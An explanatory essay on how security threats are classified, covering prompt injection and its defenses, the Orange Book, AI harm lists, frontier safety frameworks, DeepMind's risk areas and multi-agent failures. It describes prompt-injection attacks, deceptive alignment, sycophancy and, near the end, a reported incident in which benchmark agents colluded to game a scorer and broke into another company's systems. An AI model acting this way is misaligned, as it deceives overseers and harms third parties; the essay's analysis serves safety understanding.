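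Google's engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own Android developers added slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines. A repair that removes a class of weakness and also saves work is much more likely to spread than one that slows programs by 67%.

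Rust's memory-safety guarantee depends on the code in unsafe blocks being correct, and these blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. The flaw that Google caught was an old-fashioned buffer overflow in one of them. An older safeguard, a memory allocator that surrounds some allocations with memory the program can't access, had already made the flaw impossible to exploit. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft team using AI agents found memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger them, because the unsafe code underneath relied on an unwarranted assumption.

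Existing C and C++ code will also stay in use for years. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) argues for hardening it with several narrower guarantees. One of these keeps attackers from changing a function's return address or local variables, and the widely used compiler LLVM already offers a practical version. The narrower definitions therefore become useful again for protecting code that nobody will rewrite.

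### Prompt injection gets its name

The email assistant that obeys a stranger's message also has a weakness, and people disagree about how to describe it. In September 2022 the researcher Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task if the text to translate contained a contrary instruction. The next day Willison (2022), a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, because programmers were building prompts by joining their instructions to text from strangers, as careless web developers had done with SQL commands.

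The analogy with SQL injection suggested a fix. Willison hoped for a version of the parameterised query, in which a programmer would send the model instructions and data as separate inputs, but he said he didn't know whether this was feasible. A reader soon pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately, and it was still vulnerable. Four days after proposing the name, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the then-current design of language models.

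Researchers still tried to separate instructions from data. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes StruQ as putting the two in separate channels and relying on a model trained to follow only the instruction channel. This requires retraining the model and changing how applications interact with it, which is difficult for a customer who rents a model from another company. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) likewise aims for a clear separation between prompt and data, so that instructions in the data have no influence.

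StruQ trains a model to ignore injected instructions, and its results depend heavily on who tests it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects these results. StruQ's original tests found attack success rates near zero. Later researchers used an optimisation method to design attacks specifically against StruQ, and these succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on one set of tests and almost always on another. SecAlign, a defense of the same kind, did somewhat better, with attacks succeeding 46% and 88% of the time on the same two sets. Models with either defense also became less useful at their ordinary tasks while under attack.

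A parameterised query wouldn't fail this way, because the database's grammar determines what is a command. StruQ gives the model two channels, but training only makes the model more likely to follow instructions in one of them. The CWE's early list grouped SQL injection with other attacks that depend on special characters or reserved words, such as a quotation mark that ends a piece of text. Ordinary language has no such characters to remove, since any sentence might be an instruction.

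### The NCSC's objection and the confused deputy

David C bases his case against the analogy on this difference. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary that already exists. A language model predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or labelling the data, only tries to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. These measures can make attacks harder, and he recommends some of them. But he worries that security staff who think of SQL will expect a complete fix and will build products that are unsafe without one.

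He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a much older idea from Hardy, whose *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, at the timesharing company Tymshare:

1. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. Engineers wanted the compiler to record statistics in its own directory, so they gave it permission to write any file there.
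3. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
4. A user named the billing file as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The system saw that the compiler had permission and allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had the right to access the billing file, but the user did not. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some programs needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file were already so complicated that one version contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

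Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for their own output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not carry out the attack.

Separating data from instructions would not have prevented the failure at Tymshare, because the compiler already treated the file name as data. The failure happened because a program with more authority than the user acted on the user's choice. For the email assistant, this description shifts attention from whether the model can recognise a stranger's instruction to what the model is allowed to do after reading one.

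David C thinks the classic version of the problem can be cured but the language-model version can't, because the model can always be confused. He therefore recommends limiting what the system can do with ordinary, predictable code, and keeping logs that might reveal an attacker's failed attempts. He also repeats a rule from a social media discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then lose access to any tool that a stranger shouldn't control. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests not using a language model.

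The rule's own author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. An employee who wants help answering customers needs an assistant that can read a stranger's message and then act. Capabilities, in the security sense of narrow permissions, would be less drastic, since the employee could authorise a reply to one named customer and nobody else. That works for a specific request but not for "deal with my inbox", where the employee relies on the assistant to decide whom to write to.

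Another problem is deciding who wrote which text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most systems of this type trust whatever the user enters, even though a user may paste in a stranger's text without noticing what it contains.

Test results for limits outside the model are encouraging but limited. Progent checks each action an assistant attempts against rules meant to give it only the privileges it needs. Ordinary code enforces the rules, though a language model may write them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. Over three runs, Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent did no better, at 2.6%. However, they used only one template for that attack and did not try the kind of optimised attack that broke StruQ, so the comparison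 with StruQ is suggestive at best.

Narisetty and colleagues also complicate the claim that the SQL analogy leads people to the wrong repair. They group prompt injection with buffer overflows and SQL injection, the comparison David C calls dangerous, yet they too conclude that engineers must enforce limits outside the model. They reason that structure defeated the earlier attacks where detection had failed, and that a language model cannot supply that structure itself. Two opposed descriptions of the weakness have led to much the same design, though repeated failures of defenses inside the model may have contributed more to that result than either description.

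### The lethal trifecta

By 2025 Willison was unhappy that many people took his term "prompt injection" to mean a user tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing. He calls that jailbreaking and considers it a different problem. He wrote that developers who confused the two would often ignore prompt injection, because they didn't care if a chatbot embarrassed the company that made it. This is one developer's observation rather than a survey, but it describes a direct way for a category's name to affect defenses.

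*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the danger after the combination of capabilities that creates it, rather than after injection. An assistant is at risk if it has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to send information out. Each of these is useful and fairly safe without the other two. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three, which they can do by checking their list of connected tools before any message arrives, without having to judge whether a particular email is malicious.

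Willison distrusts products that try to detect attacks. Vendors advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures that show how much repeated attempts help. In tests of indirect prompt injection against coding assistants, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

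Companies had already been removing one of the three capabilities when they fixed their products. Willison lists more than a dozen systems in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. These fixes left the model as easy to confuse as before, and they don't protect users who connect tools from different suppliers, since no single supplier controls the combination. Some tools also have all three capabilities on their own. One that connected assistants to the code-hosting site GitHub could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish the results.

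Email has the same problem. A mailbox holds private data and strangers' messages, so an assistant that can also send mail has all three parts of the trifecta. A user who follows the advice has to give up one of the main reasons for having the assistant. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An assistant that can read mail and edit a calendar, but can't send anything out, would pass Willison's check and could still delete appointments on a stranger's orders.

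## Sorting threats by the harm they cause

A harm-based classification separates an assistant that leaks private mail from one that deletes appointments, even if the same stranger's message caused both. The best-known classification of this kind in computer security has three categories. A loss of confidentiality means someone has read information they had no right to read. A loss of integrity means someone has changed data improperly, for example by moving a meeting to the wrong day. A loss of availability means people can't use a system when they need it, as when a calendar disappears.

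The best argument for sorting threats by harm is that the public and lawmakers care about harm. A voter who has never heard of prompt injection may still have a firm view on whether a chatbot should help someone make a nerve agent. A legislature can write a law about mass deaths without predicting which flaw will lead to them. Sorting by harm therefore lets people set priorities before anyone knows the mechanism. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that the company published its safety framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the danger levels the framework describes. When tests of a model called Astra gave cause for alarm in August 2026, OpenAI already had a written threshold to compare the results with.

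The drawback of sorting threats by harm is that it gives engineers much less guidance than sorting them by mechanism. Somebody has to work out which controls would prevent each harm, and may choose badly.

### The Orange Book

In 1983 the US Defense Department published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, as its standard for grading the security of commercial computer systems, and it revised the standard in 1985. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner traces it to a problem the Air Force had in 1970. Its airlift command needed to process occasional classified missions on its new mainframes while staff without security clearances used the same machines. A task force of experts had just concluded that no existing technology could keep the secrets from those users.

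Military researchers responded by developing mandatory access control. Under ordinary "discretionary" control, individual users decide who may see their files. Under mandatory control, every file has a label such as Secret or Top Secret, every user has a clearance, and the operating system enforces two rules that ordinary users can't waive. A program can't read files labelled above the level it is running at, and it can't write to files labelled below that level. The second rule protects against programs with hidden functions. Without it, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance might run a doctored text editor that copied every document into a file anyone could read.

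Both rules prevent disclosure. In their basic form, neither stops a program running at Secret from corrupting a Top Secret file by overwriting it, because writing to a higher level doesn't leak information.

The Orange Book had seven classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1. Class C2 required discretionary controls, logs of what users did, and assurance that a new file would not contain the remains of a deleted one. B1 added labels and the mandatory rules. Higher classes required stronger evidence that the design was sound, and A1 required that it be formally verified. Officials called B1 "training wheels" because they expected vendors to move quickly through it to B2 and above.

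The counts in Lipner's history add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions, and only 15 were at class B2 or higher. By 1990, just two general-purpose operating systems had reached those classes. That year Digital Equipment, a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation because it saw too small a market. The government had meanwhile turned its attention to C2, with the slogan "C2 by '92" and a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems.

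### What Clark and Wilson thought businesses needed

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that the Orange Book addressed a military problem. Businesses have secrets too, but they mainly want to prevent fraud and error, which are failures of integrity. Labels and clearances do little to prevent these. Two clerks in an accounts department may see all the same ledgers, but the company still needs to control how each of them can change the figures.

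Clark and Wilson built their policy on two mechanisms that accountants already used. The first is the well-formed transaction. Suppose a company owes a supplier £800. To pay, a clerk runs a program that subtracts £800 from both the cash account and the amount the company owes. The clerk can't edit either figure directly, and the program always changes both, so the books still balance.

A dishonest clerk can get around this by inventing a supplier, because payments to an imaginary company still balance. Clark and Wilson's other mechanism, separation of duty, splits the purchase among several people, so the clerk would need accomplices. One employee authorises the order, another records that the goods have arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth approves the payment once the three records agree.

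An Orange Book system compares a user's clearance with a file's label, while Clark and Wilson's system checks whether this user may run this program on this data. Someone must also certify that the payment program works correctly and that no employee has permission to carry out every step of a purchase. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that both policies need reliable logins and logs, but a vendor could build everything class B1 requires and still have neither of the mechanisms that an accounts department needs.

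Researchers took up the argument quickly, holding a workshop on integrity policy at Bentley College in Massachusetts in October 1987. NIST held another, on data integrity, in January 1989. *Integrity in Automated Information Systems*, a 1991 technical report from the government centre that ran the Orange Book evaluations, concluded that a single definition of integrity was probably impossible and also unnecessary. European governments nonetheless included integrity in their joint criteria of 1991, which defined security as confidentiality, integrity and availability together.

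### Cost, delay and demand

The evaluation process was troublesome enough to explain much of the Orange Book's failure. IBM expected its RACF security product to earn a C2 rating but got only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed this to the lack of a control over data left behind by deleted files. IBM's engineers thought such a control would slow the system too much. Later disputes between evaluators and vendors were harder to foresee, such as what counted as an "object" that needed protection. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant. Evaluators also insisted on design documents even for the lower classes. Vendors paid staff or contractors to write these documents, but their own developers didn't use them.

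A standard devoted to integrity would have had the same trouble with the same evaluators. The international Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book in 1999, was a rough test of this. It could cover integrity as well as disclosure, but its early evaluations required just as much paperwork, and Lipner reports that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others.

Customers ignored even the controls that vendors did finish, which cost and delay do not explain. Vendors completed 28 evaluations at B1, so products with labels and mandatory rules were on sale. But according to Lipner, it was evident by 1990 that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. Clark and Wilson's argument gives reason to expect this. Even military users had difficulty. In an experiment with military email, a system built on the formal model behind the two rules was almost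 unusable, because the rule against writing downward stops anyone reading Secret mail from sending an unclassified reply. Designers could add exceptions, but these undermined the guarantee that had justified the model.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, diverting significant research effort and some of the vendors' effort into "blind alleys" that included mandatory security. He knew both sides, having reviewed the Orange Book before its release and later run a security programme at Microsoft, but this is still one participant's judgement. He also notes that class C2 features are common today, and leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

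The emphasis on disclosure therefore seems to have steered government money, research, and vendors hoping to sell to the government. It had much less influence on how businesses protected their accounts, because bookkeepers had balanced entries and divided duties long before there were computers and didn't need an official category to keep doing so.

### Lists of harmful content

AI developers use long lists of harmful content to build and test filters, and much shorter lists of catastrophes to decide when a model is safe to release. MLCommons, an industry consortium, compiled one of the most widely used content lists for its AILuminate benchmark, which it released in December 2024. The list has 12 hazards:

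- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- hate, defamation, privacy violations and infringement of intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice

Testers send a model prompts for each hazard, and automated judges decide whether its replies are acceptable.

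Meta's Llama Guard 3, a language model that screens what users ask and what other models reply, uses nearly the same list. It adds elections and the abuse of code-running tools, for a total of 14 categories. The developer puts the list and the conversation into Llama Guard's prompt, and the model returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category the text violates.

Categories largely determine what this sort of defense detects, because people use the list of categories to label the examples that train the classifier. If the list has no entry for election misinformation, the classifier has no instruction to flag a false polling date, and a benchmark built on the same list won't reveal the gap. Filling the gap takes less work than changing the Orange Book, which required years of negotiation between governments. A developer can write a new category into the classifier's instructions, although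 the classifier may be less accurate on a category that wasn't in its training data.

The lists also mix types of harm with subjects. Medical advice does harm only when it is wrong or somebody misapplies it, and sexual content may harm nobody. Subject categories suit a filter because it can recognise a subject in a piece of text, but they are much less useful for harms that no single request reveals.

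### Short lists of severe harms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a far higher bar. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure how close a model is to enabling it. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or infeasible to remedy. Three categories met these criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

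Governments drew up similar lists. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same four risks in a template for companies that have to write a framework.

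California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It counts an incident only if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law does not list manipulation among these causes.

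The thresholds matter as much as the categories. An AI-assisted poisoning that killed 200 people would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but fall far short of OpenAI's. California also requires the harm to come from a single incident. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each, committed with a model's help, would cause $2 billion in losses, but no single fraud would come close to the legal threshold.

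All of these short lists omit most of the harms that concern MLCommons, such as defamation, hate and self-harm. This is reasonable if other work addresses them, and OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. But the short lists come with a commitment to hold a model back, and that commitment doesn't cover the harms left off them.

### Biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's framework ties safeguards to categories of harm. For each tracked category, it defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability and specifies what the company must do at each. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and it must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders.

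A model rated High in cybersecurity needs all of that and, before large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against its own misbehaviour. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only the protection against theft. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking might get past the monitoring and isolation it relies on to control every other risk.

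Developers built defenses against biological threats first. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make biological weapons. The new safeguards included classifiers to detect this kind of assistance. Anthropic deliberately kept them narrow, so they did not address fraud or harassment. In June 2025, as its models approached the High capability level in biology, OpenAI announced plans that included stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

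OpenAI introduced its cybersecurity safeguards later, and they were more extensive. It first treated a model as High in this category in February 2026. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It tightened security, paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

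By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model on September 3 but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

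The category appears to have led to this defense, but an earlier incident may also have contributed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks because of the break-in, and it modelled one of its tests of Astra on the incident. In that test, the older model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so the restrictions on its release are better evidence of the category's effect.

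The category also left OpenAI a lot of freedom. The April 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and decided during those weeks which safeguards were adequate. Constantin reported on August 18 that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

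### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's original framework of December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, so the company tested for it. In 2024 it found that GPT-4o's political articles were no more persuasive overall than those of professional writers, but were more persuasive in three of twelve cases. OpenAI rated the model a borderline medium risk, which did not prevent its release.

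Tracking persuasion as a category may have delayed one product. In February 2025, OpenAI kept the model behind its "deep research" tool out of its developer API, saying it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. The framework did not require this, since the model's rating was again only medium.

Two months later OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that persuasion did not fit because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm and its criteria. OpenAI also believed that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It did not specify which criteria persuasion failed, but deaths caused by a propaganda campaign are hard to count, and a campaign that shifts opinion over months is not instantaneous.

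OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category. The Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, would set rules on manipulation. OpenAI would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators would continue to look for influence operations. The company also mentioned its work on technical standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

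Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's tracked categories. They had reason to worry. For each tracked category, OpenAI must measure a model before release and hold it back above a certain level. The replacements include a ban on political campaigning, which takes effect only once customers have the model and depends on investigators catching the people who break it. OpenAI could fairly reply that monitoring suits this harm better. A propagandist needs many accounts and a large audience, so investigators may learn more from how people use a model than from testing how convincing its essays are.

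In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back under another name in a second document, published to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, as the EU code does. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release.

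## Sorting threats when the AI system is the adversary

The EU's code and OpenAI's newer framework both list loss of control over a model as a severe risk. A misaligned system can cause this without a human attacker, in which case the system itself is the adversary. Alignment researchers, who try to prevent this, also sort threats by access, mechanism and harm, but they use the terms differently.

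Suppose the email assistant deletes all of next week's appointments, and this time no stranger told it to. Access now means what the developer and the user permit the system to do, and they let this assistant edit the calendar. The mechanism is whatever gave it the wrong aim. Perhaps its developer rewarded it during training for calendars without clashes, and an empty calendar has none. The harm is a week of lost appointments. A far more capable system could leave people unable to correct it or shut it down.

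Sorting by access leads to defenses that companies already use against untrustworthy staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, recommends treating a model as an untrusted insider. The developer would limit what the model can access, keep logs, look for unusual activity and run the model in a sealed-off environment. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to have more specialised jobs than human employees, so developers should be able to give them narrower permissions.

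### How a system gets the wrong aim

The deleted appointments are an example of specification gaming, in which the developer sets a flawed objective and the system satisfies it without doing what the developer wanted. Sycophancy is a real example. If the people rating a model's answers prefer those that match their own views, the model learns to agree with its users. Shah and colleagues cite a test in which a model's assessment of an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time.

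This category supports research on amplified oversight, which aims to help people judge work they could not check on their own. In one version, two copies of a model criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose flaws the judge would have missed.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for answering the messages that matter most to its user, and in the training mailboxes those were always the messages marked urgent. The assistant may learn to answer whatever is marked urgent. The fault appears only after release, when advertisers start marking their mail urgent. Better judges would not have helped, because the judges made no errors. The research programme that addresses this threat is robust training, in which developers train the system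 on a wider range of situations, search automatically for cases where it fails, and keep training it after release.

Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. In their example, a company rewards a coding system for every change that goes into the product, and the system learns to pursue accepted changes instead of good code. It takes small shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the company trusts it with more permissions, it slips in a weakness that lets it release code without review.

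Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about such a system. Anthropic warns, in discussing its own model audits, that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Deception is therefore a reason to pursue two kinds of research that rely less on the model's outward behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside the model. AI control researchers assume that the model may be misaligned, and use monitoring and limited permissions to prevent serious harm anyway.

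These categories overlap. Shah and colleagues think that deceptive alignment requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and an ability to plan. They consider planning very likely to develop as systems improve, and specification gaming is already common. They are least sure that training will produce harmful long-term goals, which they rate as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. Better objectives and broader training should therefore make deception less likely too. But if developers train a system on its monitor's verdicts, the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

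### DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues divide the risks from AI into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to do harm that its developer does not want.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

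"Knowingly" here covers any cause of the harm that lies in the system or its training, even one the system could not put into words. A loan-scoring system that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned if some part of it responds to their group. But a chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

Shah and colleagues openly designed the division around defenses. They wanted each area to contain risks that similar measures could reduce, so they sorted risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. This complicates the idea that categories steer defenses, because here the available defenses helped determine the categories.

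Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They argue that mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well as it does for human error. Developers can test systems, release them in stages, check each action before it takes effect, and keep AI out of situations where one error would be disastrous. Shah and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as military systems that competing states deploy in a hurry.

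They set structural risks aside for a different reason. They call this a much bigger area, but say each problem tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't supply. This argument is about who should act, and it gives no reason to think the harm would be smaller. A company can reasonably make it, provided that somebody else takes on the work.

Like OpenAI's framework, DeepMind's plan for misuse calls for safeguards once tests show that a model could enable severe harm. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts risky uses to vetted customers and protects the weights from theft. Testers then try to break these safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of them to make up for the much greater effort a real attacker may put in. For misalignment, the developer relies first on oversight and robust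 training, and on the insider defenses if the training fails.

### A harmful order, and a system that exceeds it

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to steal one company's customer records. The agent finds the company well protected, so it breaks into a supplier instead and erases the supplier's logs. The theft is misuse, but the attack on the supplier looks like misalignment, because the agent knowingly did harm that neither its developer nor its user had requested.

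Read literally, DeepMind's definition counts even the theft as misalignment, because it compares what the system does with what the developer wants, and the developer did not want it to steal for anyone. Shah and colleagues accept such overlaps. They write that their division is "not a categorization" and give a mixed case in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They advise developers to combine the measures for both areas, but leave open whether mixed cases need special defenses.

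This advice works only if someone notices both the misuse and the misalignment. An investigator who files the case under misuse may close the criminal's account but leave the next customer with an agent that attacks bystanders. If the investigator files it under misalignment instead, the agent may be retrained while the criminal remains free to try again. A monitor that blocks the break-in helps in either case, because it works whether the criminal or the agent came up with the idea.

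Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, an agent that never exceeded its instructions would have left the supplier alone, but it would also steal more reliably when told to. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that robustness, AI control and especially good governance will be essential.

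### Do these categories miss groups of systems?

Shah and colleagues write that examining a model alone is enough to assess misalignment for specific inputs, because a flawed objective or a wrongly learned goal is a property of the model. For the other three areas, they say, an assessor has to look at how people use the system.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It distinguishes three ways a group of systems can fail. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In conflict, systems with different goals leave everyone worse off than they needed to be. In collusion, systems cooperate when people want them to compete.

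Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training one driving model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each had learned its own country's rule, so testing either one under that rule might not have revealed a problem. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

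Collusion directly threatens alignment research, because many safety schemes use one AI system to check another. Having two copies of a model criticise each other is useless if they cover for each other. Hammond and colleagues found very few investigations of whether these schemes would still work if the systems colluded.

Anthropic later simulated an AI consultancy and an AI software team, and found that groups of agents reached less ethical but more effective solutions than a single agent did. Flint et al. (2026) studied the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Quadir reports in *More different when AI agents work together, study suggests* that groups running the same model on the same task could reach opposite outcomes simply because one group was larger.

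*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument from groups of agents to whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence over the systems that run society in small steps, without a sudden takeover or a hostile AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities. Every employer might have a good reason to automate, and every AI system might do exactly what its owner wanted, in which case testing each system on its own would reveal no failure.

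DeepMind's division of risks does include this danger. Shah and colleagues list gradual loss of control as a structural risk, and they expect better alignment techniques to help, since governments could then require companies to train models toward particular standards. Critics can still complain that the plan does little about the danger, even though it has a category for it.

Another reply is that researchers should first learn to make a single advanced system safe. Hammond and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do this, and that groups of systems are harder to make safe. But they argue that success with one system would not be enough, because capable, well-aligned agents with very similar objectives could still produce disastrous results together.

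*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios themselves for their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because workers who are losing their jobs can vote for limits on AI long before they lose all influence. However, a government that fears falling behind its rivals may not impose those limits.

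Hammond and colleagues admitted in February 2025 that their concern about groups acting as a single agent was partly speculative. They knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had done this in an obviously risky way. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a strong candidate for such a case.

### How OpenAI's isolated agents joined forces

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how these agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages the agents had exchanged.

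OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, intending each to work alone. Many were unintentionally given impossible tasks. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the way the instructions require. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents had permission to install software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for each other.

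More than 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents seem to have wanted information about how OpenAI would score their work. They had quickly worked out the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it.

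The agents divided up the work, and some coordinated others. Some ran experiments to help the group that risked ruining their own chances. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't learn how the scorer treats the submission. In the group, an agent about to submit could arrange for the others to receive information about the scorer after it had stopped.

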